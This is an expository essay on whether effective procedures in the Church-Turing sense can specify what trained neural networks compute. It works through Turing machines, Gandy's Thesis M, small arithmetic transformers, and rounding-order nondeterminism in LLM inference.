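# Whether effective procedures can specify what trained AI systems compute

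## Effective procedures, Turing machines and trained networks

An effective procedure is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow by rote, with pencil and paper, to get the desired result in finitely many steps. Logicians made the notion precise in the 1930s to find out which mathematical problems calculation can solve, and much of computer science grew out of their answer. Ordinary software fits the notion easily because programmers write the instructions. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, fit it less easily because their behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that an automatic process sets, not a programmer. How far an effective procedure can describe what such a network computes is an open question, partly because "describe" can mean several things.

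Long division is an effective procedure. To divide 131072 by 4, a schoolchild takes the fewest leading digits that make at least 4, here 13. Dividing 13 by 4 gives 3, which the child writes down, and the child puts the remainder, 1, in front of the next digit to make 11. Dividing 11 by 4 gives 2 with remainder 3. Repeating this step with the remaining digits makes 30, 27 and 32, which give 7, 6 and 8, so the answer is 32768. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) sets out the method, for divisors of any length, in thirty numbered lines.

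Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained a small network on finished sums such as 131072 ÷ 4 = 32768, without giving it any rules. After 5,000 rounds of training on 64 examples each, the best versions scored 100% on 10,000 sums that had not appeared in training. The network and the child give the same answers to sums of this kind, but the score does not show whether anything like the child's remainders occurs inside the network.

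### What makes a procedure effective

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for a method to count as effective:

1. It consists of finitely many exact instructions, each of which uses finitely many symbols.
2. If someone carries it out without error, it produces the desired result in finitely many steps.
3. A human being could carry it out, in practice or in principle, with no equipment except paper and pencil.
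4. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

An effective procedure must be one that a person could carry out in principle, but it need not be feasible in practice. A standard example is the truth-table test, which checks whether a logical formula is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables. A formula with 40 variables needs a table of about a trillion rows. Nobody will ever fill one in by hand, but the method is still effective because the definition sets no limit on time or paper except that both be finite.

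The fourth condition, that the procedure requires no insight, is the vague one. Long division seems to break it when the divisor has several digits, because pupils have to guess how many times 256 goes into 1677, for example, and a good guess looks like a small act of insight. The thirty-line version replaces the guess with a rule that a person with no feeling for numbers could follow. It divides the front part of the number, 16, by the leading digit of the divisor, 2, which gives 8. It then lowers that by one for as long as the product is too large. 8 × 256 is 2048 and 7 × 256 is 1792, which are both too large, but 6 × 256 is 1536, which fits.

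### Turing's clerk

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person, one of many thousands of clerks who did calculations by rote for businesses, governments and research establishments. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) asked what such a clerk can do, and arrived at his machine by reducing the clerk's work to what affects the result.

The clerk writes symbols on squared paper, which Turing argued could just as well be a single long strip of squares. The clerk uses only finitely many kinds of symbol, because with infinitely many, some would differ so little that he would confuse them. People also cannot tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, and have to compare them figure by figure. So Turing supposed that the clerk sees at most a fixed number of squares at once and shifts his gaze by at most a fixed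 distance at a time. He changes one symbol at a time, and only a symbol he is looking at.

The clerk's next step depends on the symbols in view and on his "state of mind", and Turing assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter. This assumption is the most open to attack, and Turing offered a way to avoid it. Suppose the clerk stops after every step, goes away and forgets everything. To resume, he needs a note with instructions for carrying out one step and writing the next note. The note replaces the state of mind, so the argument no longer depends on what a state of mind is.

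Decades later, the logician Kurt Gödel objected that the mind develops constantly in use, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. This objection has some force against the idea that Turing had described mathematicians, who invent new methods, but much less against his description of a clerk who follows a method someone else has fixed.

Turing's machine is a minimal model of this clerk. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A finite table lists, for each state and scanned symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The table below gives the instructions for adding 1 to a binary number. It simplifies an example from Salisbury University's *Turing Machine Examples* (2016) by merging two states that behave alike. The machine starts in the state "carry"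 with its head on the rightmost digit.

| State | Symbol scanned | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 0 | 1 | right | return |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | blank | 1 | right | return |
| return | 0 | 0 | right | return |
| return | 1 | 1 | right | return |
| return | blank | blank | left | halt |

If the tape starts as 1011, which is eleven, the head scans the last 1, writes 0 and moves left. It does the same with the next 1, so the tape now reads 1000. It then scans a 0, writes 1 and switches to "return". Two moves take it back over the zeros to the blank square at the end, where it steps left and halts. The tape reads 1100, which is twelve. If the tape starts as 111, the carry goes past the left end of the number, the third rule writes a 1 on the blank square there, and the result is 1000.

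### What the thesis claims

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function that an effective procedure can compute. A function here is a pairing of inputs with outputs. Division, for example, pairs 131072 and 4 with 32768, whatever method someone uses to calculate it. The thesis concerns human calculation by rote. People sometimes use the same name for claims about what machines in general can do, but those claims need separate arguments.

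The converse, that an effective procedure can compute whatever a Turing machine computes, is easy to show. A Turing machine's table is a finite list of exact instructions, and anyone can follow the six rules above with a pencil and without thinking.

The thesis cannot be proved in the ordinary way, because "effective" is an informal notion. Someone could derive it from axioms about effectiveness, but would then have to persuade others that the axioms capture the notion. One common argument for the thesis is that independent definitions agree. Alonzo Church, who reached his version separately from Turing, proposed two. One used the lambda calculus, which computes a function's values by repeated substitution in formulas, and the other used recursive functions, which are defined by equations from simpler functions. Emil Post imagined a worker who moves along a row of boxes and makes or erases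 marks. All these definitions, and every later attempt at an exact one, yield the same class of functions.

That is good evidence, though not conclusive. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out an error that all the definitions share. An earlier candidate, the primitive recursive functions, had already failed to cover everything calculable. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that people can calculate by rote but that is not primitive recursive. Turing's analysis of the clerk is the stronger argument because it starts from what calculating involves. It seems to have convinced Gödel, who had called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory".

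For neural networks, the most important fact about this agreement is that it covers only which functions the formalisms compute. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) describes this equivalence as extensional. A calculation by substitution and a calculation on a tape may share no intermediate steps, even when they compute the same function.

Even two tiny Turing machines can differ in this way. Suppose two rules in the table above are changed so that the machine leaves a 1 as it is and moves left in "carry", and replaces each 1 with a 0 in "return". The altered machine finds the nearest 0 first, then changes the 1s it passed to 0s on the way back. Like the original, it turns 1011 into 1100 in six moves, and the two machines agree on every binary number. But after two moves the original tape reads 1000 and the altered one still reads 1011. The machines compute the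 same function but don't share steps, because their intermediate stages don't correspond.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a test of machine thinking in which a machine must pass for a human being in typed conversation. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that, as an extreme case, a machine could in principle pass by looking up every reply in an enormous prepared table. A table for division can be much smaller, with nine million lines for dividends of up to six digits and one-digit divisors. Looking up an answer in it meets all four conditions for an effective procedure but involves no dividing.

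### What a trained network is

A neural network consists of units, each of which holds a number called its activation. To compute its activation, a unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. This function often turns negative totals into zero and leaves other totals unchanged. For example, if a unit receives 2 and 3, with weights 0.5 and −0.2 and a constant of 0.1, its activation is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. Units form layers. In one pass through the network, numbers that encode the input enter the first layer, each layer computes its activations from earlier ones, and the activations of the last layer encode the output. A digit or a word usually corresponds to a pattern over many units rather than to a single unit.

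Training sets the weights. They typically start out random. A program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and works out for each weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then moves every weight slightly in the helpful direction:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error with respect to that weight

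If the unit above should have produced 0.7, and the error is the square of the difference, one training step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weights to 0.508 and −0.188 and the constant to 0.104. This raises the activation from 0.5 to 0.556. Training repeats this step over many examples, adjusting all the weights together.

People wrote the training procedure and chose the network's layout and the formula each unit follows. They did not write the weights, which determine whether the network's multiplications and additions perform division or produce nonsense. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise says that researchers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that result. In 1950, Turing had already suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly.

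A trained network is a network with its weights fixed at particular values, and it should be distinguished from the procedure that trained it. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports an accident that shows why. After 30,000 steps of training, one small network got 86.67% of 300 unseen division problems right. Training continued to step 50,000, but the file of exercises had wrapped around to its beginning, which held only addition and subtraction, and the score on division fell to zero. The same training program, working on the same layout of units, had produced a network that could solve most of the division problems and later one that could solve none of them.

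The division networks here are all small transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which in these experiments include single digits and signs, and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. It then alternates two kinds of operation. In attention, each position gathers information from others by taking a weighted average of vectors computed at those positions:

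result at position i = a(i,1) × v(1) + a(i,2) × v(2) + …

The coefficients a(i,j) are positive and add up to 1. The network computes them afresh for every input, from how well the vector at position i matches the vector at position j, so they are not weights in the sense above. A layer usually has several attention heads, each with its own averages, so one head can draw on a digit of the dividend while another draws on the divisor. The other operation passes the vector at each position through ordinary layers of units. Finally, the network scores every possible next token. To write an answer, a program picks a token, usually one with a high score, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so each digit of a quotient takes one pass.

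This way of writing answers lets a transformer use its own output as scratch paper, which helps a great deal with harder calculations. When Qiu and colleagues moved from one-digit to multi-digit divisors, their one-layer network got only 1.2% of answers right. They then added the intermediate quotients and remainders of long division to the training examples, so that the network wrote them out before its answer. Accuracy rose to 83.9%, and to 100% when they also added layers. The steps the network writes are those of long division, but what it computes within each pass is not yet known.

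### Three questions

To ask whether an effective procedure can specify what a trained network computes is to ask at least three things.

A procedure has the same function as a trained network only if it gives the network's output on every input, including the network's mistakes. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers to divide whole numbers by 3 and drop the remainder. With numbers written in decimal notation, networks trained on 4,000 numbers were right on about 97.5% of unseen ones, and networks trained on 32,000 scored 100%. Long division therefore appears to have the same function as a network trained on 32,000 numbers, though the test covered only 5,000 unseen numbers. It does not correctly describe a network trained on 4,000 numbers, which computes a slightly different function that has no name.

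**Is there a procedure with the same steps?** Without written steps, the network failed on multi-digit sums in a pattern that long division cannot produce. With eight-digit dividends, it got the tens digit of the quotient right 10.5% of the time, about as often as blind guessing would, but it got the last digit right 90.5% of the time. In long division, a wrong remainder spoils the digits that come after it. Qiu and colleagues explain the result by a shortcut. When a division comes out exactly, the last digits of the dividend and the divisor narrow down the last digit of the quotient. For example, if the dividend ends in 4 and the divisor ends in 6, the quotient must end in 4 or 9. The evidence is thinner for the network that handled one-digit divisors perfectly. Its errors on the last digit fell earlier in training than those on the digits just before it, which fits the same shortcut but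 does not establish it.

**Is there a procedure short enough to explain the network?** Thirty rules are enough to divide any whole number by 3 on paper. The only thing to remember from one digit to the next is the remainder, which is 0, 1 or 2, and each remainder needs a rule for each of the ten digits. Gomezjurado Gonzalez's main network has about 11 million weights. If the thirty rules also matched what happens inside it, they would explain how it divides. A procedure that listed all the weights, with instructions for multiplying and adding them, could match the network in both function and steps, but someone could work through all of it without learning how the network divides.

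## What the Church-Turing thesis says about machines

One could argue from the Church-Turing thesis that some effective procedure has the same function as a trained network. On this argument, the network is a machine that computes, the thesis guarantees a Turing machine for whatever is computable, and a Turing machine carries out an effective procedure.

Effective procedures can specify what the networks people use today compute, but this does not follow from the Church-Turing thesis. The thesis covers only what a person can calculate by rote. Applying it to a network requires first showing that a person could calculate the network's outputs by rote, so using the thesis to prove this is circular.

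In 1980 Robin Gandy, a logician and student of Turing's, stated a claim about machines that would fill the gap. He called it Thesis M: whatever a machine can calculate, a Turing machine can calculate. If Thesis M holds, some Turing machine computes the network's function, and a person can follow that machine's table with pencil and paper. This version of the argument does not rely on the Church-Turing thesis.

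### Why agreement among definitions is not enough

Many writers treat something like Thesis M as part of the Church-Turing thesis, or think the same evidence supports both. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1980 that Turing, Church, Post and others had formulated "maximal classes of machines". He took the agreement among their definitions to show that every attempt to define mechanism in general leads to the same functions. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this inference the "equivalence fallacy". The agreement is evidence about what a person can calculate by rote, and it doesn't show that machines can compute nothing more.

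John Searle made a related argument in 1992. He said it "follows trivially" from Church's thesis that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. He took the thesis to mean that a computer can simulate anything that someone can characterise precisely enough as a set of steps. Church and Turing did not claim this, and their arguments about rote calculation do not support it.

Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that a computer with the right program and enough memory and time can compute any "rule-governed" function. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, uses a standard counterexample against them, the halting function. It takes a Turing machine and returns 1 if the machine eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. The rule is clear, but no Turing machine computes the function. Counting also shows that Turing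 machines cannot compute every function, because there are only as many Turing machines as whole numbers, and there are far more functions than that.

### The later theses

The later claims about machines and physical systems differ in what they cover, and so in what would refute them.

| Thesis | Claim | Kind of claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church-Turing thesis | A Turing machine can compute every function that a person can calculate by rote. | Conceptual | A rote method for a function that no Turing machine computes |
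| Thesis M | A Turing machine can calculate whatever a machine can calculate. | Empirical, if "machine" means one that physics allows | A machine that calculates something no Turing machine can |
| Maximality thesis, strong form | An effective procedure exists for every function that any conceivable machine can generate. | Conceptual | A coherent description of a machine that does more |
| Maximality thesis, weak form | The same, for machines that obey the actual laws of physics. | Empirical | A physically possible machine that does more |
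| Algorithmic version | A Turing machine can solve every problem that an algorithm in any programming language can solve. | Largely conceptual | A legitimate algorithm with results no Turing machine can calculate |
| Simulation thesis | A Turing machine can simulate any system that works in steps, or whose inputs and outputs stand in a mathematical relation. | Conceptual for all possible systems, empirical for actual ones | A system of that kind that no Turing machine can simulate |
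| Deutsch-Wolfram thesis | A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. | Empirical | A finite physical system that no Turing machine can approximate closely enough |

The strong maximality thesis is false. An accelerating Turing machine has an ordinary table of rules, but it carries out each operation in half the time of the one before. If the first takes a minute, infinitely many operations take

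1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 minutes.

To determine whether another Turing machine halts, the accelerating machine writes 0 on a reserved square and then simulates the other machine step by step. If the simulation halts, it changes the 0 to 1. After two minutes the square holds the correct value of the halting function. The strong thesis covers every conceivable machine, so this description is enough to refute it, even though relativity rules out a head that speeds up without limit. The machine also counts against Searle's version of the simulation thesis, because its steps are characterised as precisely as possible.

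It is still unknown whether the weak maximality thesis and the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis are true. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently proposed versions of the latter in 1985. The phrase "to any chosen accuracy" is needed because continuous quantities can take values that no Turing machine can write out exactly. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a system obeying the ordinary wave equation can start from computable conditions and behave in a way that would falsify the thesis, but nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible. Genuine randomness is another possible counterexample, because no Turing machine can generate a truly random sequence of digits.

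The algorithmic version of the thesis depends on what people are willing to call an algorithm. Doyle suggested in 2002 that letting a molecule settle into equilibrium is so easy, repeatable and mindless that it could count as a single step of a computation. If such steps produced uncomputable results, computer scientists would have to give up the thesis or refuse to call the process an algorithm. This version also covers only an algorithm's results, not its steps. A Turing machine changes one square at a time, so it cannot perform the steps of a system in which every part changes at once, though it may be able to calculate their result.

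### Machines that update many parts at once

A layer of a neural network is a system of that kind, since no unit in it has to wait for another. Turing's analysis of a clerk with one pencil does not cover such systems. Gandy looked for limits that would apply to machines and found them in physics: the smallest parts of a device cannot be arbitrarily small, and no signal travels faster than light. From these he developed four principles for discrete deterministic devices, which Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation*, state informally. In outline:

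1. The device passes through a series of separate states, and a fixed rule determines each state from the one before.
2. A state consists of parts, which may have parts of their own, but there is a limit to how complex this structure can be.
3. The basic parts have limited size and come in a limited number of types, and they determine the whole state uniquely.
4. Each part of the next state depends only on a limited neighbourhood in the present one.

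Gandy proved that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a device satisfying these principles can. His main example was John Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All cells change at the same time, and a pattern can grow without limit, so there is no fixed bound on the number of simultaneous changes.

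In Conway's Game of Life, a row of three living cells becomes a column in the next generation. The middle cell has two living neighbours and survives, the two end cells have one each and die, and the cells directly above and below the middle have three each and come to life. If a clerk updates the grid in place, starting with the left end, he erases that cell and leaves the middle one with only one living neighbour, so it wrongly dies too. He can avoid this error by keeping the old grid and filling in a new one beside it. Each finished grid then matches a generation of the game, although the half-filled grids do not. A person can calculate a layer of a neural network in the same way, taking its units in any order as long as the previous layer's numbers stay on the page.

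Gandy's theorem establishes Thesis M for discrete deterministic devices only if all such devices satisfy his principles, and Copeland and Shagrir deny that they do. In one of their examples, an ordinary Turing machine that prints only 1s shares a tape with another that prints only 0s. In an imagined universe, the timing of the machines' steps follows no computable pattern and happens to make the shared tape record which Turing machines halt. Gandy conceded that the fourth principle fails under Newtonian physics, which allows signals of any speed. Copeland and Shagrir consider it an open empirical question whether real physics permits any discrete deterministic device that breaks the principles.

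Wilfried Sieg later recast the principles as axioms, much as algebra has axioms for groups. *Human and Machine Computation* (Szabó 2017) sets them out. Each state of a computable dynamical system is finite. At each step, a fixed rule finds patterns of a limited number of kinds, changes each one locally, and assembles the next state from the results. Further axioms ensure that the results fit together where neighbouring changes overlap. Sieg proved that a Turing machine can reproduce any such system. This approach needs no general thesis about devices, because checking a particular device against the axioms shows whether the theorem covers it. Anyone who proposes a device stronger than a Turing machine can be asked which axiom it breaks.

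De Pisapia made this check for artificial neural networks in 2000. Szabó reports that the networks pass because a unit's activation depends only on the finitely many units that feed into it. De Pisapia allowed any real number whose digits a Turing machine can generate, without rounding. He also covered simple training rules in which the change to a weight depends only on the two units it connects. Transformers are slightly harder to check because attention averages over many positions at once, and the number of positions is limited only if the length of the text is. Splitting the average into single additions removes the need for a length limit.

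### Networks on digital hardware

When a network runs on an ordinary computer, the chip holds a finite number of bits, and at each clock tick logic gates update each bit based on a few others. This meets Gandy's and Sieg's conditions, so some Turing machine computes what the network computes, however the open questions in physics are resolved.

More directly, Pineda (2019) points out in *The Mode of Computing* that people specify artificial neural networks as Turing-computable functions and run them as standard programs on standard computers. The program and the weights together are a finite list of exact instructions, so the premise missing from the opening argument is true of these networks by construction. Pineda also infers that distributed representation in them is only simulated, because the computer stores every number in its own place. That doesn't seem to follow, because whether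 a digit corresponds to a pattern over many units depends on how the activations vary with the input, not on where the chip stores them.

Random sampling and variable rounding in real systems are only apparent exceptions. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, but the scores they choose from are not random, and most programs get their random-looking numbers from a fixed calculation. Turing described such a method in 1948, using the digits of π in place of a random source. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order on different runs, which changes the rounding slightly, but there are finitely many possible orders and a person could follow any of them.

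Hardware more powerful than a Turing machine would not change the answer much either. A model that accepts a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary has finitely many possible inputs. If it also has finitely many possible outputs and always gives the same output for the same input, a finite table can specify its function, whatever hardware it runs on. More powerful hardware could matter only where input length is unlimited or quantities are continuous, as in mathematical models of networks with arbitrary real-valued weights.

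### The same inference about brains

Nobody wrote a program for the brain, so we can't show that it computes by pointing to its program. Piccinini examines several attempts to derive the computational theory of mind, the view that computations in the brain explain mental capacities, from the Church-Turing thesis. He uses Copeland's term "Church-Turing fallacy" for the general mistake of supposing that if the mind is a mechanism, the thesis shows that it computes, or at least that a Turing machine could simulate it.

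Piccinini distinguishes a modest claim about physical systems from a bold one. The modest claim is that Turing machines can compute whatever a computing mechanism computes. He finds this plausible for brains, since there is little reason to think neurons exploit exotic physics, but it applies only after someone has shown that the brain is a computing mechanism. The bold claim covers every physical system, so it includes the brain whether or not the brain is a computing mechanism. Genuine randomness would falsify it. Even if some version were true, it would also hold for stomachs and storms, so it could not explain what is special about minds.

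Judson Webb argued in 1980 that people, like Turing machines, have only finitely many internal states and can distinguish only finitely many states of their surroundings. Piccinini replies that Turing had a reason to assume this about a clerk, who will make mistakes if he confuses one state with another. That reason does not apply to someone catching a ball, and neuroscientists routinely describe neurons with continuous quantities.

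Daniel Dennett's 1978 argument is harder to dismiss. A theory that explains intelligence using smaller intelligent parts has explained nothing, so its basic parts must do only what "any fool can do", which Dennett said brings them under Church's thesis. Piccinini accepts this for theories that explain behaviour by procedures. But a theory can also explain a system by its components and their organisation, without any procedure, as biologists explain digestion. The units of a trained network meet Dennett's requirement, since they only do simple arithmetic. This doesn't show whether a network that divides also follows anything like long division, and on Piccinini's view only an investigation of the mechanism could settle such a question.

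### From nerve nets to procedures and back

McCulloch and Pitts (1943) linked neural networks to Turing machines soon after Turing introduced his machines. Biophysicists already had mathematical theories of neural networks, but according to Piccinini (2004), the use of logic and Turing's notion of computation was new. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* assumes that a neuron either fires or does not, and that it fires if, one time step earlier, enough of its excitatory connections were active and none of its inhibitory ones were. Under these assumptions, each neuron corresponds to a logical statement about its inputs.

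One of their examples is an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, and one that stays there feels cold. They wrote this as two rules:

heat(t) = warm receptor fired at t−1, or cold receptor fired at t−3 and not at t−2

cold(t) = cold receptor fired at t−2 and at t−1

They then built a small network that follows both rules. Here the description came before the network, whereas with a trained network the description comes after.

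McCulloch and Pitts also stated that a net with a tape attached can compute exactly the numbers that Turing machines can, while a net without one can compute only some of them. They thought this gave Turing's definition a "psychological justification". It does so only if real brains work like their nets, which Piccinini says was not plausible even then. They were more careful about learning, where they showed how to replace a net whose connections change with a fixed net that behaves in the same way. The fixed net may take different steps to compute the same function, and they added that neither of them considered this equivalence a factual explanation. They also noted that behaviour alone does not reveal which net produced it.

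In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (published in 1956 from work done in 1951), the logician Kleene asked exactly which patterns a nerve net can detect in its past input. He found part of McCulloch and Pitts's treatment obscure and started again. If a net has two inputs and only the last three moments matter, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible input records. To detect any set of records that excludes the one in which nothing fires, Kleene used one neuron for each record in the set and a final neuron that fires if any of those did, which makes the net a lookup table. In one of his examples the table needs 40 entries, although a short formula picks out the same records and leads to a much simpler net.

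Kleene characterised what nets can detect when patterns reach back indefinitely, and showed that other finite automata, devices with a fixed number of states and no tape, have the same limits. Such a device can track whether an input has fired an even number of times, but it cannot always tell whether two inputs have fired equally often, because the difference may grow too large for its states to record.

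John von Neumann drew a much broader conclusion from McCulloch and Pitts. In *General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), he wrote that a suitable finite network can realise anything that people can put "completely and unambiguously" into words. Taken literally, this is false. "Fires when both inputs have fired equally often" is unambiguous, but Kleene's result shows that no finite network can do it. The halting function is also easy to put into words, but a finite network couldn't compute it even with a tape. Piccinini calls von Neumann's statement perhaps the earliest example of the Church-Turing fallacy.

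The converse is that people can describe completely and unambiguously in words whatever a finite network does, which von Neumann called "obvious." This is the direction that matters for trained networks. It is obvious for the formal networks he had in mind, because their units follow known rules and anyone can list their connections. Applying it to a brain requires assuming that neurons are units of that kind. Both cases also require assuming that a list of connections counts as a description of what the network does.

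Von Neumann thought it possible that no verbal definition of visual similarity would be simpler than a description of the connections in the visual part of the brain. It is easy, he wrote, to describe how an organism might recognise triangles with straight sides, and one can add triangles with curved sides, with gaps in their outlines, or with only some shading to suggest them. But the description gets longer and vaguer with each addition, and triangles are a tiny part of what people can recognise as similar. If he was right, a procedure with the same function and the same steps as the visual part of the brain would exist, but it would be no shorter than a description of the connections.

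## Writing a trained network out as a procedure a person could follow

Anyone who has the weights of a network that runs on a digital computer can write down an effective procedure for what the network computes. The procedure lists the weights, the order of the multiplications and additions, and the rule for rounding each result. Every instruction calls for arithmetic that a clerk can do on paper.

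### A network with six weights

"Exclusive or" takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network with two units between input and output can compute it:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2 × h2

A person can choose these weights by hand, but the instructions would look the same if training had produced them. In full, they are:

1. Multiply x1 by 1 and x2 by 1, and add the products. If the total is below zero, write 0 for h1. Otherwise write the total.
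2. Multiply x1 by 1 and x2 by 1, add the products, and subtract 1. If the total is below zero, write 0 for h2. Otherwise write the total.
3. Multiply h1 by 1 and h2 by −2, and add the products. Write the total as y.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first four rows cover every possible input to "exclusive or", and the network gets them all right. The last row is outside the task because "exclusive or" is not defined for halves, but the procedure still returns 1.

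A larger network needs a longer list of the same kind. For a transformer, the list also includes the table that splits text into tokens and the formulas for the attention coefficients. Those formulas use exponentials, which have endless decimals, but the computer calculates them to a fixed number of digits by following fixed steps, which the list can include.

The list must also include the rules of the computer's arithmetic. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, use a simplified model in which every number lies on a finite grid. On one very coarse grid, sizes run from 0 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5, and totals wrap round to 0 at 4, so 3 + 2 is 1. With inputs 3 and 2 and the same weights, the small network gives y = −3 in ordinary arithmetic but y = 1 on this grid, because the sum is different.

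### How long it would take

For each token, a network multiplies by each weight about once and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for code, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) both use this count. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 14 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would take about 440 years to finish them.

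Attention requires additional operations, and their number grows with the length of the text. By the formula in *CWM*, a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers needs about 260 million more operations per token, on average, when the text is 1,000 tokens long. This adds only eight years per token. The question adds more time, because the clerk has to process all its tokens before producing the first token of the answer. For a ten-token question, that would take about 4,400 years.

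The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, so a person would need about 3,100 years to process one token. The written procedure would need rules for choosing which weights to use. The choice depends on a fixed function of the token's number in the vocabulary in some early layers, and on scores the network computes in the others. Copying out all the weights at one a second would take another 50,000 years.

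None of this counts against the procedure's being effective, any more than it does for the truth-table test.

### The network's function and its task

An effective procedure has to produce the desired result. The listing does so every time if the desired result is whatever the network outputs, but it isn't guaranteed to produce the correct answer to the task that the network learned from examples.

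The list of instructions for the small network is also an effective procedure for "exclusive or", because "exclusive or" has only four cases and the table shows that the list gives the right answer in each. The clerk has no instruction to stop when given other inputs, so the list still produces a number. For example, inputs of 2 and 1 give −1, which isn't a possible answer to "exclusive or".

One of Gomezjurado Gonzalez's networks for dividing by 3 was trained on only 4,000 numbers and occasionally gives a wrong quotient. A clerk who followed its listing without making a mistake would get the same wrong quotients. These would be correct values of the function the network computes, so the listing is an effective procedure for that function but not for division.

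The networks trained on 32,000 numbers are a less clear case. They made no errors in testing, so their listings may well be effective procedures for dividing numbers by 3 within the range of the test. To establish this, someone would have to run every number in the range or find a proof. Training does not produce the kind of statement used to prove that long division works, which is that after every step, including the last, the part of the dividend used so far equals the divisor times the quotient so far, plus the remainder, and the remainder is smaller than the divisor.

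Most tasks people give language models have no exact definition of a correct answer, so whether an output is an error depends on more than the network.

### Rounding and the order of addition

The procedure must specify the order in which to add numbers, because rounding can make the order affect the total. In a common 16-bit number format, the largest value is 65504, and the values near it are 32 apart. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65504, −65504 and 1. From left to right, the first two cancel and the total is 1. Adding the last two first gives −65503, which the format cannot hold, so the result rounds to −65504 and the total is 0.

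Differences like this can change what a chatbot writes. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave a large language model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The program always chose the highest-scoring token, so the responses should have been identical, but the model produced 80 different ones. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 said "New York City".

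Thinking Machines found that a model can give different answers to the same prompt because a server processes several users' requests together, and the software divides up its sums differently depending on how many there are. One user's answer therefore depends on how busy the service is. A common explanation, that the parallel parts of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, is wrong, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same bits. When the company kept the order of addition the same however many requests were processed together, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

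One way to complete the listing for such a service is to prescribe a single order of addition. This gives one function of the prompt, although the service will sometimes depart from it. The other way is to include the software's rules for dividing up sums and take the server's load as a further input. The procedure then computes the same function as the service, but that function depends on the load as well as the prompt.

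Writing down the order precisely takes some work. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) devised a compact description that fixes every bit of a matrix multiplication's result by recording details such as where the software cuts a long sum into parts. The chipmaker NVIDIA does not fully disclose how its matrix library does this, so they worked it out by experiment. Their version matched the library bit for bit, except where they had found a bug in the library, which a listing of what the real system computes would have to include.

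The chips add numbers in undocumented ways. Badash and colleagues multiplied two short lists of numbers whose product should be 0.002, and one NVIDIA chip gave 0.0020 while another gave 0. They then worked out how each chip adds. To test whether a chip adds a certain group of products first, they gave the group huge values that cancel out and made all the other values tiny. If the total was the same as with the group set to zero, the chip had added the group separately. Using the results of such tests, they reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, through a series of simple operations that a clerk could also carry out.

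In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) changed the software instead. They made the order of addition depend only on the sizes of the matrices and avoided the undocumented circuits. Three generations of chips then produced results identical to the last bit in all seven test cases. With NVIDIA's library, no test case gave identical results on all three.

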